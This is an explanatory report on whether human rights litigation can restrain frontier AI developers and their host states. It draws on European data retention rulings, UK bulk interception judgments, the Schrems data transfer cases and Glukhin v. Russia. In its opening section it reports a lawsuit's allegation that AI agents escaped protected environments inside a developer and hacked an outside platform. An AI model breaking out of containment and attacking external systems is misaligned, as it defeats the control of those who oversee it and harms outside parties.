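# Can human rights litigation constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI?

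## What human rights law can demand, and of whom

Human rights litigation uses courts to enforce rights that a treaty or constitution guarantees, such as the rights to life, privacy and equal treatment. Judges have relied on such rights to annul surveillance laws and to order governments to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Lawyers and campaigners now want to know whether such litigation can also restrain the companies that build the most capable AI, and the states that host them. In November 2026, four US nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They sued under a California unfair competition statute, and no human rights treaty would have given them a direct claim against those companies.

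### Frontier AI, in development and in use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies make. The San Francisco plaintiffs use much the same definition in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which describes frontier systems as "those at the leading edge of AI capability". This year's frontier model will be ordinary in two years, so a judge who wanted to restrain "frontier AI" would have to tie the order to named companies or to some measure of capability.

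Development is the work before release, above all training, in which engineers adjust a model's internal settings by running very large amounts of data through it. Deployment is release and use. The Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), divides a system's life into eight activities in its guide for officials, the *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These activities run from planning and data collection to retirement, and often repeat.

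For a litigant, the coarser split between development and deployment matters more. Most people harmed by a model encounter it after release, so deployment usually produces both the injury and the claimant. A case against development has to rest on something that happens during training, such as the use of someone's personal data, or on a forecast of harm. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence follows this split by exempting research and development unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception may prove broad. The San Francisco plaintiffs allege that in July 2026 AI agents escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked an outside platform.

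### Who owes the duties

Human rights treaties bind states, but they also affect companies indirectly. The ECHR places no direct duties on a business unless it carries out a public function, and nobody can bring a complaint against a company before the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the treaty.

The most straightforward way to bind companies to a human right is legislation. A parliament writes the right into a statute, as the EU did for privacy with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and individuals or regulators then enforce the statute against companies.

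Another is horizontal effect, the application of a fundamental right between private parties. Suppose a magazine prints photographs of a woman's family holiday. She asks a national court for an injunction ordering the magazine to stop, and the judge weighs her privacy against the magazine's freedom of expression. If the judge refuses, she can complain in Strasbourg that the state, through its courts, failed to protect her. The magazine is never a defendant there, but a ruling in her favour changes what national judges will let magazines print. The steps would be the same if a company's chatbot invented a criminal record for her. EU law goes a little further. For a few rights, including non-discrimination, it lets one private party rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights directly against another.

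The last route is a general civil claim for negligence, public nuisance or unfair competition. The claimant may not mention human rights at all, or may use them only to argue how much care a company owes the public.

Sir Geoffrey Vos (2024), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, observed in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* that human rights have always protected individuals against groups and the state, and that people now also assert them against international corporations in environmental cases.

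### What a state must do, and what it may do

States have negative obligations to refrain from certain acts, such as police reading your letters without good reason, and positive obligations to act, including by protecting people from one another. Claims about frontier AI rely on positive obligations, because private companies build most of it and any fault of the state lies in failing to act. Negative obligations would be relevant if the state owned or controlled the developer, or used it as an agent.

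A state's positive obligation to prevent harm arises only when its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real risk. According to the Council of Europe, the state may then have to take measures that depend on the case, such as regulating and supervising the business, studying the likely effects before granting a licence, warning the public of dangers (including those that have not yet materialised) and giving victims a remedy. The Strasbourg court gives states wide latitude, called the margin of appreciation, in choosing among these measures. The margin narrows as the threat becomes more serious, and the Council of Europe accepts that serious AI risks could narrow it considerably.

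Claimants can also cite *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police retention of DNA and fingerprints. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology bears special responsibility for striking the right balance. The case concerned a government's own use of the technology, and it is an open question whether the remark also covers a government that merely hosts pioneering companies.

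Some rights are absolute. For example, no emergency or public benefit can justify torture. The right to life is nearly absolute, since a state cannot suspend it even in an emergency, except for deaths from lawful acts of war. But even an absolute right does not create an absolute duty to prevent harm. States must act diligently and reasonably within their resources, so a court that accepted that frontier AI threatens lives would still have to decide which precautions were reasonable.

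Privacy and freedom of expression are qualified rights, which a state may limit if it can show that the limit has a clear and accessible legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary. Necessity includes proportionality, so the measure must suit its aim, go no further than it needs to, and harm the individual no more than the aim justifies. If thieves keep stealing bicycles from a town's station, the council could probably justify a camera pointed at the bicycle rack, under a published rule, with footage that it deletes after a week. It probably could not justify putting cameras with microphones on every street and keeping the recordings for two years to stop the same thefts, because the single camera would have prevented most of them.

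Judges developed this test for state actions. When a state is accused of doing too little, the Strasbourg court applies a looser test of whether the authorities struck a fair balance between competing interests. The stricter test applies again when a state regulates, because companies also have rights to property (including intellectual property) and expression, and can require the state to justify restricting those rights.

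Lawyers disagree about whether the rights in the ECHR, drafted in 1950, suit AI. The Strasbourg court reads the ECHR as a "living instrument", in the light of present-day conditions, and the Council of Europe expects it to handle AI in that way. *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) likewise expects the court to proceed case by case, building on its existing judgments. Vos, however, doubted that the right to a fair trial or the right to private life guarantees a human decision where people would want one, and suggested that lawmakers may need to create a new right. His later *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025) again raised the possibility of amending the ECHR.

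His worry is limited to machines that decide matters such as custody disputes or prison sentences. A catastrophic accident fits much more easily under the existing right to life, and the difficulty there is proof. Judges have had little chance to settle any of this. The European Court of Human Rights (2025) described both AI regulation and AI case law as still in their initial stages, and as of January 2026 it had not ruled directly on AI. The closest it had come was *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), on facial recognition.

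### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies directly but do not bind them. They have three parts: states have a duty to protect people against abuses by business, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy.

To respect human rights, a company should make a public policy commitment, have a process for repairing harm, and carry out human rights due diligence. Due diligence means continually finding out whom the business might hurt, preventing that harm, tracking the results and reporting on them. A company that causes or contributes to harm should help to repair it, but one that is only linked to the harm through its operations need not provide the remedy itself. If a company cannot deal with everything at once, it should start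 with the most severe or irremediable harms, which would put the disasters AI developers themselves warn about near the top.

The Council of Europe noted in January 2026 that nobody had yet written general AI-specific guidance on corporate human rights responsibility. The Principles still matter in court, because a judge deciding what a careful company would have done can consult them as evidence of accepted standards.

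### Where claims go

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints from individuals, groups and organisations against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, once the complainants have exhausted the remedies at home. Its judgments bind the state concerned. The court had 53,450 cases pending at the end of 2025, and its "impact" cases, the ones with wide significance, took 28 months on average, down from 64. AI companies can replace their leading models several times in 28 months, and the national proceedings add to that time.

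The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets EU law, including the Charter, mostly by answering questions that national courts send it. It can also declare EU legislation invalid. Because regulations such as the GDPR bind companies directly, its rulings on them affect companies as well as governments.

National constitutional courts can strike down statutes that violate the constitution. Countries differ widely in who can bring a case. Germany lets individuals complain directly to its Federal Constitutional Court, while some countries admit only cases from other courts or from politicians.

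In the United States, federal courts apply a constitution that mostly restrains government and rarely requires it to protect people from private harm. State courts apply state constitutions, consumer statutes and judge-made civil law, which give claimants more grounds for suing a private company.

UN bodies such as the Human Rights Committee examine individual complaints against states that have accepted the procedure, but their findings are not binding. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, has not accepted the Committee's complaints procedure.

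### Six stages

Whatever the forum, a claim has to get through the same six stages, and it can fail at any one of them.

1. Jurisdiction. The court must have power over the defendant, and under the ECHR the victim must also come within the state's reach. Article 1 of the treaty obliges states to secure rights to "everyone within their jurisdiction". The drafters chose those words over "residing in their territories" so as to cover people who are merely present. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) describes jurisdiction as a threshold: the judges settle it before the merits, can raise it unprompted, and keep it apart from the question of whether the state is responsible. A resident of Oslo whom a Californian model harms is plainly within Norway's jurisdiction. What Norway could have done about training in California is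 a different matter.

2. Standing. The claimant needs a personal stake, which Strasbourg calls victim status. US federal courts ask for a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a court order could redress. A danger that everyone shares equally gives no one an obvious personal stake. Future danger is harder still: Warren (2025), in *The Narrative Purpose of Climate Change Litigation*, points out that law is better suited to remedying past harms than to communicating harms to come.

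3. Breach. Against a state, the claimant must show an unjustified interference or a positive obligation that the state failed to meet. Against a company, the claimant must show that it broke a statute or a civil duty.

4. Causation. Here it helps to sue the state. In *E. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2002) the Strasbourg court held a state responsible for failing to take reasonably available measures that could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm. Civil courts usually ask for more, namely that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

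5. Remedy. Strasbourg declares a violation, may award compensation and generally leaves the state to choose how to comply. A constitutional court can annul a law. A civil court can award damages or grant an injunction. Claimants who want to stop a company's training run need the injunction, and judges are cautious with injunctions against harm that has not yet occurred.

6. Compliance. The defendant has to obey, and conduct has to change. Courts have few means of forcing a government to act. For Strasbourg judgments, a committee of the member states' own ministers supervises what happens next.

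### Lawsuits that matter without a win

Strategic litigation is the use of lawsuits to change law, policy or conduct beyond the parties to the case. Its best-known model is the campaign against school segregation in the United States, which led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Practitioners treat the judgment as one step in a longer campaign.

Rink, in *Conceptualizing U.S. Strategic Climate Rights Litigation*, sorts the effects of such cases by whether they change the law or the wider society, and by whether they come before or after the final ruling. A preliminary decision that lets a novel claim proceed changes the law a little, even if the claimants eventually lose. Press coverage of the filing may change society. Rink compares climate cases with the resistance that followed *Brown* and argues that conservative courts and weak enforcement limit what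 rulings achieve directly, and that the cases contribute more by raising awareness, offering new ways to describe the problem and mobilising people politically. Rink once worked for the law firm that brought many of these cases, and so has some reason to find value in them. But Rink also describes the risks of losing in court, diverting money and effort from other work that needed them, and making advocates complacent.

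Warren writes that lawyers often file climate cases to test new legal arguments, expecting to lose. She concedes that the material results mostly fall short of what the claimants asked for. Earlier critics were harsher, arguing that litigation gives lawyers control of a movement and leaves it with famous judgments that change little in practice.

Claimants can also benefit from a case they lose. They may obtain internal documents, force the defendant to take a formal position, or persuade a judge to make findings of fact that survive the loss. These benefits could matter more against AI developers than they did in climate cases. Climate claimants could build on decades of published science, whereas the company that trained a frontier model holds much of the evidence about how it behaves before release.

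The indirect effects of a lawsuit are hard to measure, since no one can observe the same campaign without it. Their value also depends on how soon the harm could occur. Warming accumulates over decades, so campaigners who lose one case can use it to win the next. Someone who fears a single irreversible accident from a model now in training gains much less from a change in public opinion five years later, and sues mainly to get an injunction.

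## How courts struck down blanket data retention in Europe

In response to rights lawsuits, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) declared the EU's entire Data Retention Directive invalid on 8 April 2014 because it violated the rights to privacy and data protection. Governments have spent the twelve years since trying to recover as much of it as the court will allow, and some have more or less carried on as before.

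### The directive and the people who sued

The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive in March 2006, after bombings in Madrid and London. Member states had to make telecoms companies keep records of all their customers' communications for between six months and two years, so that police could use them to investigate serious crime. The companies had to record who contacted whom, when, for how long and with what equipment, as well as where mobile phones were. The records did not include the content of calls or messages. But if a woman phoned a cancer clinic at nine, her sister ten minutes later and an employment lawyer that afternoon, anyone who read the log could guess most of what she said.

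The Irish government challenged the directive first, but it argued only that the EU had adopted it under the wrong treaty provision, and it lost in 2009. Digital Rights Ireland, a company that campaigns for human rights in communications technology, brought the privacy challenge in the Irish High Court in August 2006. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-293/12, Digital Rights Ireland*, the company's complaint went back to 2002, when a minister allegedly directed telecoms companies to retain data. In 2010 the High Court ruled that the company could sue in the public interest over other people's privacy.

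National judges cannot annul EU legislation, so in 2012 the Irish High Court asked the CJEU whether the directive was valid. The Austrian Constitutional Court sent similar questions the same year, after complaints from the provincial government of Carinthia and more than 11,000 individuals. The CJEU heard the cases together and gave its judgment nearly eight years after the Irish case was filed.

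### The reasoning in Digital Rights Ireland

The judges began with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. They found that the records, taken together, could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships in detail. Keeping the records interfered with both rights, and letting police read them interfered further. The claimants did not have to show that anyone had misused their data, or even that the data were sensitive.

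Under the Charter, no aim can justify a measure that destroys the essence of a right. The court decided that the directive stopped short of that, since companies did not keep the content of communications and had to follow some data security rules. It also accepted that fighting serious crime is a legitimate aim and that phone records help investigators. Critics had pointed out that criminals could switch to anonymous means of communication, but the judges replied that a measure can be suitable even if some people can evade it.

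The directive failed on necessity. Because the interference was so serious, the judges left the EU legislature little discretion and asked whether the rules went beyond what was strictly necessary. They found several faults:

- The rules covered practically the whole European population, including people with no link to crime, and made no exception for those with a duty of professional secrecy, such as lawyers.
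- Each country could define "serious crime" for itself, and police did not need approval from a court or independent body before reading the records.
- The minimum of six months and the maximum of two years applied to every kind of data, however useful it was.
- Companies could take cost into account when deciding how well to protect the data, and could store it outside the EU.

In *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), the CJEU announced its ruling and called the directive's interference with fundamental rights "wide-ranging and particularly serious". The Advocate General, who advises the judges, had suggested keeping the directive in force while the EU repaired it. The judges refused and declared it invalid from the day it took effect. Less than a year earlier, in May 2013, the court had ordered Sweden to pay €3 million for implementing the directive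 late.

The judges listed the faults together without explaining whether blanket retention was unlawful in itself or only without better safeguards. Governments that wanted to keep their own retention laws chose the second interpretation.

### From a near-ban to graded exceptions

Annulling the directive did not annul the national laws that had implemented it. The Swedish company Tele2 announced the day after the judgment that it would stop keeping the records, and the Swedish regulator ordered it to start again. In July 2014 the British parliament took only days to pass a replacement statute, which several people, including the MP Tom Watson, challenged. Both disputes reached the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

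The CJEU ruled on national retention laws in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* in December 2016. It no longer had an EU retention law to review, so it relied on a 2002 directive that makes electronic communications confidential but lets states create limited exceptions. A national retention law is such an exception and therefore has to comply with the Charter. The court held that states could not order general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime, and even with safeguards on access. States could still order targeted retention, for instance of data on people connected to a serious offence, or on everyone in an area with a high risk of one.

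Governments then argued that national security was outside EU law altogether. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net and others brought the cases that tested this, and in October 2020 the CJEU rejected the argument, because the laws imposed duties on private companies. But it also gave the governments a good deal of what they wanted. The judgment set up a scale on which more important aims justify more intrusive retention. With a later change for internet protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that identify a connection online, the scale looks like this:

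| Aim | What a state may make companies keep |
|---|---|
| National security, when the state faces a genuine and serious threat that is present or foreseeable | Everyone's traffic and location data, for a limited but renewable period, if a court or independent body can review the order |
| Serious crime | Traffic and location data for targeted people or places; everyone's IP addresses for a limited period; existing data that police ask a company to preserve (a "quick freeze") |
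| Ordinary crime | Everyone's basic identity data; since 2024, everyone's IP addresses too, under strict technical conditions |

The 2024 change came from another case brought by La Quadrature du Net, this time against the French system for catching people who share copyrighted files. Rights holders collected file-sharers' IP addresses, and a public authority matched them to names and sent warnings. The CJEU had previously treated blanket retention of IP addresses as a serious interference, because investigators could use them to reconstruct someone's browsing. It now held that the interference need not be serious if companies keep IP addresses strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's life. Fighting ordinary offences, including copyright infringement, can then justify blanket retention.

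Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling goes. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that some call it a turnaround, others a refinement, and others a decision confined to its facts. The board of EU data protection regulators insists that it cannot justify blanket retention of more revealing data. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar has since advised the CJEU to allow general retention of traffic and location data too, provided that companies keep the categories separate throughout and retain only what is strictly necessary. The court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises his September opinion, which does not bind the judges. They have yet to rule. If they agree with him, the 2016 ban on keeping everyone's records would largely be replaced by rules on how to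 store them.

### What governments did

Belgium shows how long a state can keep replacing annulled laws. Its Constitutional Court annulled the first retention law in 2015. Parliament passed another in 2016, and the court struck down several of its provisions in 2021, after the first La Quadrature ruling. Parliament passed a third in 2022, and five new actions against it led to the case on which Szpunar advised. He thinks this law also fails, because it covers a very broad set of data without real separation and lets companies decide some of what they keep and for how long. Belgium had a retention law in force for most of this period.

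Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the national law in 2010, four years before the CJEU acted. A weaker replacement passed in 2015 never really operated, because German courts and then the CJEU found it incompatible with EU law. The government is now trying again with a bill that would make internet providers store IP addresses for three months. A parliamentary committee scheduled a hearing on it for 7 October 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Anhörung zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung im Strafverfahren* (2026). In mid-November the Piratenpartei was still urging members of parliament to vote it down in *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026).

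France used the exception for national security. Its government asked the Council of State, the highest administrative court, to disregard the CJEU's ruling. In 2021 the Council of State declined, but accepted that France faced a lasting threat that justified keeping everyone's data. The legal scholar L. M. Landerer, cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal, argues that France has turned the exception into the rule. In a report, French Senate rapporteurs doubted the claim that the conflict arose because judges did not understand police work, since about 20 governments had explained their practical needs to the CJEU in its main retention cases.

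Ireland, where the litigation began, kept its own retention statute until 2022. It changed the law only after Graham Dwyer, a convicted murderer, challenged the use of his phone records and the CJEU ruled that April that the statute broke EU law. The Irish courts still upheld his conviction.

*Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands have no general retention law for criminal investigations. Police there use data that companies keep for business reasons or preserve on request. In Italy, by contrast, phone and internet traffic data is in effect kept for six years for investigations of organised crime and terrorism. In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to take action against states that had kept laws based on the annulled directive. Campaigners led by European Digital Rights (EDRi)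 were still asking for enforcement in 2025.

The claimants changed the law across the EU, but practice changed only in some countries. If the CJEU tells national judges that a statute breaks EU law, they must refuse to apply it. But a parliament can pass a slightly different statute much faster than claimants can litigate, and someone then has to bring a new case.

### The Commission's plans

The Commission, which proposes EU legislation, is considering a new retention law. An expert group it set up in 2023 recommended common rules, and the Commission held public consultations in 2025. It planned to finish an impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and possibly present a proposal by the end of June. González Vidal and Mildebrath wrote that, as of July, the Commission had not published the assessment, and a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state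 had reservations.

Most governments want new rules, and most say these should respect the CJEU's limits. But the 15 that answered a 2025 survey considered targeted retention insufficient and wanted national security kept out of EU law, so they hope for more freedom to retain data than the court has allowed.

Nobody has good figures on how much blanket retention helps. Police forces questioned for a Commission study in 2020 could not say reliably in how many cases the data had been decisive. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2026 study of 11 countries between 2000 and 2019, which found that crime fell after retention laws came in, but with a delay of at least a year. The effect seemed to come from people believing they were under surveillance, not from more arrests. European judges have never required such figures. They accept that the data can be useful and decide the cases on the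 law's scope and safeguards.

### What frontier AI has in common with data retention

The campaigners won in 2014 because they had a binding charter, a court that could annul EU legislation, and a particular statute to attack. The Charter became legally binding only in December 2009, after Ireland had lost its case. The statute mattered just as much because judges could see its faults in the text, so the claimants didn't need internal company documents or forecasts of what might go wrong. The companies also had little reason to defend it, since storing the records cost them money, and Tele2 was glad to stop.

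Frontier AI developers also collect data about enormous numbers of people without distinguishing between them, and the EU may soon pass a law that expressly allows this. In October 2026 the member states' governments agreed their position on changes to the EU's data rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the changes as simplification, and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that they would open personal data to AI training. The Parliament still has to agree. If the change becomes law, someone whose data a developer used could sue in a national court and ask it to refer the provision to the CJEU. The judges could then ask many of the questions they asked in 2014, such as whether the law treats everyone's data alike, however sensitive, and whether it limits how long developers may keep the data or who can access it.

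Striking down a law that permits AI training would achieve less than striking down the Data Retention Directive did in 2014. The directive required companies to keep data, so its annulment removed that obligation. A law on AI training would only permit what developers already want to do, and without it they would fall back on the general rules of the GDPR, which also leave some room for training. Removing one person's data from a trained model is also much harder than deleting a telecoms company's logs.

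Challenging the EU's AI Act, its main law on AI, would be counterproductive for someone who wants stricter rules, because annulment would remove the duties it imposes. A claimant could instead challenge an amendment that weakens the Act, such as the one that lawmakers have already adopted, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), but would have to argue that the Charter requires the stronger version. Supporters of data retention have similarly argued that states must keep phone records to protect people from crime. Mildebrath and González Vidal consider the point unsettled and think that such a duty would probably arise only in exceptional circumstances. Opponents answer that legislatures have wide latitude and that there is little evidence that retention works. A government accused of regulating AI too weakly could give much the same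 answer.

The larger obstacle is that no statute requires anyone to train a frontier model. A company, usually an American one, decides to do so, and the CJEU cannot annul a business decision.

The retention cases apply more directly when governments use AI. In 2020 the CJEU allowed states to order automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data, but only for national security and for a limited time. The criteria for the analysis must be reliable, non-discriminatory and set in advance, and a person must check each positive result. Two years later, in a case about airline passenger records, the court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria without human review. An intelligence agency would have to meet these conditions to use a frontier model to search a whole population's phone records for suspects.

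## How courts limited mass surveillance and transatlantic data transfers

The retention cases concerned records that telecoms companies keep until police ask for them. Intelligence agencies can also copy communications directly from the cables that carry internet traffic, or demand them from companies such as Facebook. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began to reveal how much of this surveillance the United States and Britain were doing. Campaigners and journalists took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook to the Irish data protection regulator.

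### Bulk interception in Strasbourg

The campaign group Big Brother Watch and others lodged the first of three applications in September 2013. They could show that their work made it likely that British intelligence had intercepted their messages, but they could not prove it. The judges examined the law itself rather than any particular interception.

*The Grand Chamber, Bulk Interception and a Curate's Egg* describes four stages of bulk interception. An agency copies the traffic on selected cables. Computers search it with "selectors", such as an email address or a more complex query. Analysts examine some of the matches, and the agency stores and uses what they found. If a charity worker in Leeds emails a colleague in Nairobi, a computer may copy the message and discard it almost at once. But if the colleague's address is a selector, an analyst may read it. The court held that every stage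 interferes with privacy, lightly at first and more seriously as the process moves towards examining one person's messages.

In May 2021 the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, ruled that bulk interception does not in itself violate the ECHR. The judges gave states wide discretion in choosing how to detect threats from people who hide their activities online. For ordinary wiretaps the court looks for reasonable suspicion of a particular person, but that test is poorly suited to a method meant to discover unknown threats.

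The judges required "end-to-end safeguards" in its place. Officials must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, a body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the start, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards. National law also has to define eight things clearly. The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) checked the British rules, which rested on a statute of 2000, against each of them:

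| What the law must define | The court's view of the British rules |
|---|---|
| Grounds for authorising interception | Fairly broad, which other safeguards could make up for |
| Circumstances in which an agency may intercept someone's communications | Clear enough |
| Procedure for authorisation | Deficient: a minister issued the warrants, and applications did not give the categories of selectors |
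| Procedures for selecting, examining and using material | Deficient: selectors linked to an identifiable person needed no prior internal approval, and ministers described what analysts could read in very general terms |
| Precautions when sharing material | Adequate |
| Limits on duration and storage, and rules on deletion | Adequate, though the published rules should ideally have included the shorter storage periods that agencies used in practice |
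| Independent supervision | Valuable |
| Independent review afterwards | Robust |

The responsible commissioner's office actively supervised interception. In 2016 it inspected 970 warrants, equal to 61% of those in force at the end of the year. The judges still held that good checks during and after an operation did not make up for the missing ones at the start.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *UK surveillance regime* (2021), all 17 judges found that Britain's interception regime violated the right to privacy. They also found that it violated freedom of expression, because agencies could search for journalists' confidential material without independent approval. However, the court voted 12 to 5 to uphold the rules under which Britain asked foreign agencies for material they had intercepted.

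### What changed in Britain

The court ruled only on the 2000 statute, which Parliament had replaced with the Investigatory Powers Act in 2016. According to the Council of Europe's *United Kingdom*, a notice from December 2024, the new system has a "double lock" in which a minister authorises a bulk warrant and a senior judge must approve it before it takes effect. Applications must state the purposes for which analysts may examine the material. An analyst who wants to target an identifiable person for the first time needs a second official to confirm that this is necessary and proportionate. Regulations from 2018 made requests for communications data subject to a serious crime threshold and independent authorisation.

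The judgment led to one change in the statute. The Home Office (2023) said that the 2016 Act had already removed many of the faults but still did not protect journalists adequately. Since 2024, agencies have needed approval from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the independent watchdog, before searching intercepted material for journalists' sources or confidential information. After the agencies and the commissioner's office asked about urgent cases during drafting, the government added an exception that lets a senior official approve an urgent search before the commissioner reviews it. If the commissioner later disagrees, the approval lapses, but what the agency has already done remains lawful.

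The Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with Strasbourg judgments, closed the case in December 2024, more than eleven years after the first application. The double lock predates the ruling by five years, so the ruling cannot have caused it. The pending applications may have put some pressure on Parliament, but so did Snowden's disclosures and critical official reviews, and nobody can separate their effects. According to Privacy International, the government later admitted in a settlement with two other applicants that the old interception regime had violated the ECHR.

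### How Schrems reached Facebook

EU law lets companies send personal data abroad only under certain conditions. Transfers are easiest when the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that the receiving country protects personal data adequately. In 2000 the Commission adopted one for US companies that promised to follow a set of privacy principles, an arrangement known as Safe Harbour. Facebook's Irish subsidiary used it to send European users' data to the United States.

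Schrems complained in June 2013 that US agencies could access the data there. The Irish regulator refused to investigate because Schrems could not show that the NSA had looked at his data and because the Commission had already approved the arrangement. He challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which referred questions to the CJEU.

No European court can give orders to the NSA, and Schrems did not need one to. His claim worked like this:

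1. EU law binds Facebook's Irish subsidiary, which may export data under an adequacy decision only if the destination really does protect them.
2. US law lets intelligence agencies demand data from Facebook's American parent.
3. The protection is therefore inadequate, and the Commission was wrong to approve it.
4. The Commission's decision is an EU act, so the CJEU can declare it invalid. Facebook then has to find another legal basis for the transfers or stop them.

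The court considered US surveillance law only as a fact about the country receiving the data. It had no power over US surveillance, but it could block data transfers to the US.

In October 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union invalidated Safe Harbour. It held that "adequate" protection means protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU, and that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. The Court had not made that second criticism of the Data Retention Directive. It also held that national regulators must examine complaints like Schrems's, although only the Court can annul the Commission's decision. Azoulai and van Der Sluis (2016), in *Institutionalizing personal data protection in times of global institutional distrust*, trace the case to the actions of Schrems and Snowden. Without Snowden's documents,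 Schrems could have said little about secret programmes.

The Commission approved a successor, Privacy Shield, in 2016. It included an Ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. In July 2020, the CJEU annulled that approval too, in *Schrems II*. The court found that the US programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that the Ombudsperson did not give Europeans proper judicial protection (DataGuidance, 2020).

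The court left standard contractual clauses in place as another basis for transfers. These are model contracts that commit the foreign recipient to protect the data. But a company using them must check whether the law of the destination country allows the recipient to keep its promises, and must stop sending data if it does not. Thousands of companies therefore had to assess American surveillance law.

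Facebook kept transferring data under these clauses. In May 2023, ten years after the complaint, the Irish regulator fined its parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend the transfers. Seven weeks later the Commission approved a third agreement, and Meta never had to suspend the transfers.

### The third agreement

In October 2022 President Biden issued an executive order limiting US signals intelligence to listed objectives and to what is necessary and proportionate. The order also led to a Data Protection Review Court, which can review complaints from Europeans. Based on these reforms, the European Commission approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

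Congress had not passed a law to support the reforms. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, stresses that the new "court" sits inside the Justice Department and that its independence depends on an order any president can change.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who also sits on the board of the French data protection regulator, challenged the agreement in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued that the new review body lacked independence and that bulk collection needed prior authorisation. In September 2025 the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, dismissed his entire claim on the merits without deciding whether he had standing. It considered the review body independent enough and held that *Schrems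 II* requires judicial review of bulk collection afterwards but not approval beforehand.

The EU judges required less of the United States than the European Court of Human Rights had required of Britain four years earlier. British agencies need independent approval before they start bulk interception, but European companies may send data to the United States even though its agencies do not need that approval.

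Latombe appealed to the CJEU on 31 October 2025, and the court had not ruled by 19 November 2026. The United States is among the other parties to the appeal (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, judged that the General Court's ruling left the framework politically fragile and still untested in the higher court.

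The General Court assessed the framework as it stood in 2023, and the facts have since changed. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection, so noyb argues that the framework has lost its legal basis. In July, the board of EU data protection regulators asked the Commission to review the framework.

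American and EU officials told a conference in November that the ruling made no practical difference. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that it mainly concerns the commercial side of the agreement, not government access to data. She may be right about the FTC, but a president with firmer control of executive bodies also has more power over a review body inside the Justice Department. In July, Rath (2026) reported in *Datentransfers in die USA* that Schrems would sue again. His lawyers were drafting the case in August, but he had not filed it by mid-November.

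### Facial recognition in Moscow

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom the authorities were prosecuting over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram and identified Glukhin within two days. They arrested him at an underground station a week after his protest. According to Glukhin, the officers told him that facial recognition cameras had spotted him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities of a demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object".

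In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted Glukhin's claim that police had used facial recognition to identify him, although he could not prove it because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The government avoided the question when the judges asked. The court reasoned that nothing else explained such a quick identification and that the government had itself cited the decree that put the cameras in the underground.

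In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and freedom of expression. The court held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, but police had used it against a peaceful man accused of a minor offence. Russian law also set no limits on whom police could target or for what kind of offence. The court declined to decide whether facial recognition is acceptable in general. Cocito (2024) reads the judgment as allowing the technology if states adopt detailed rules and adequate safeguards.

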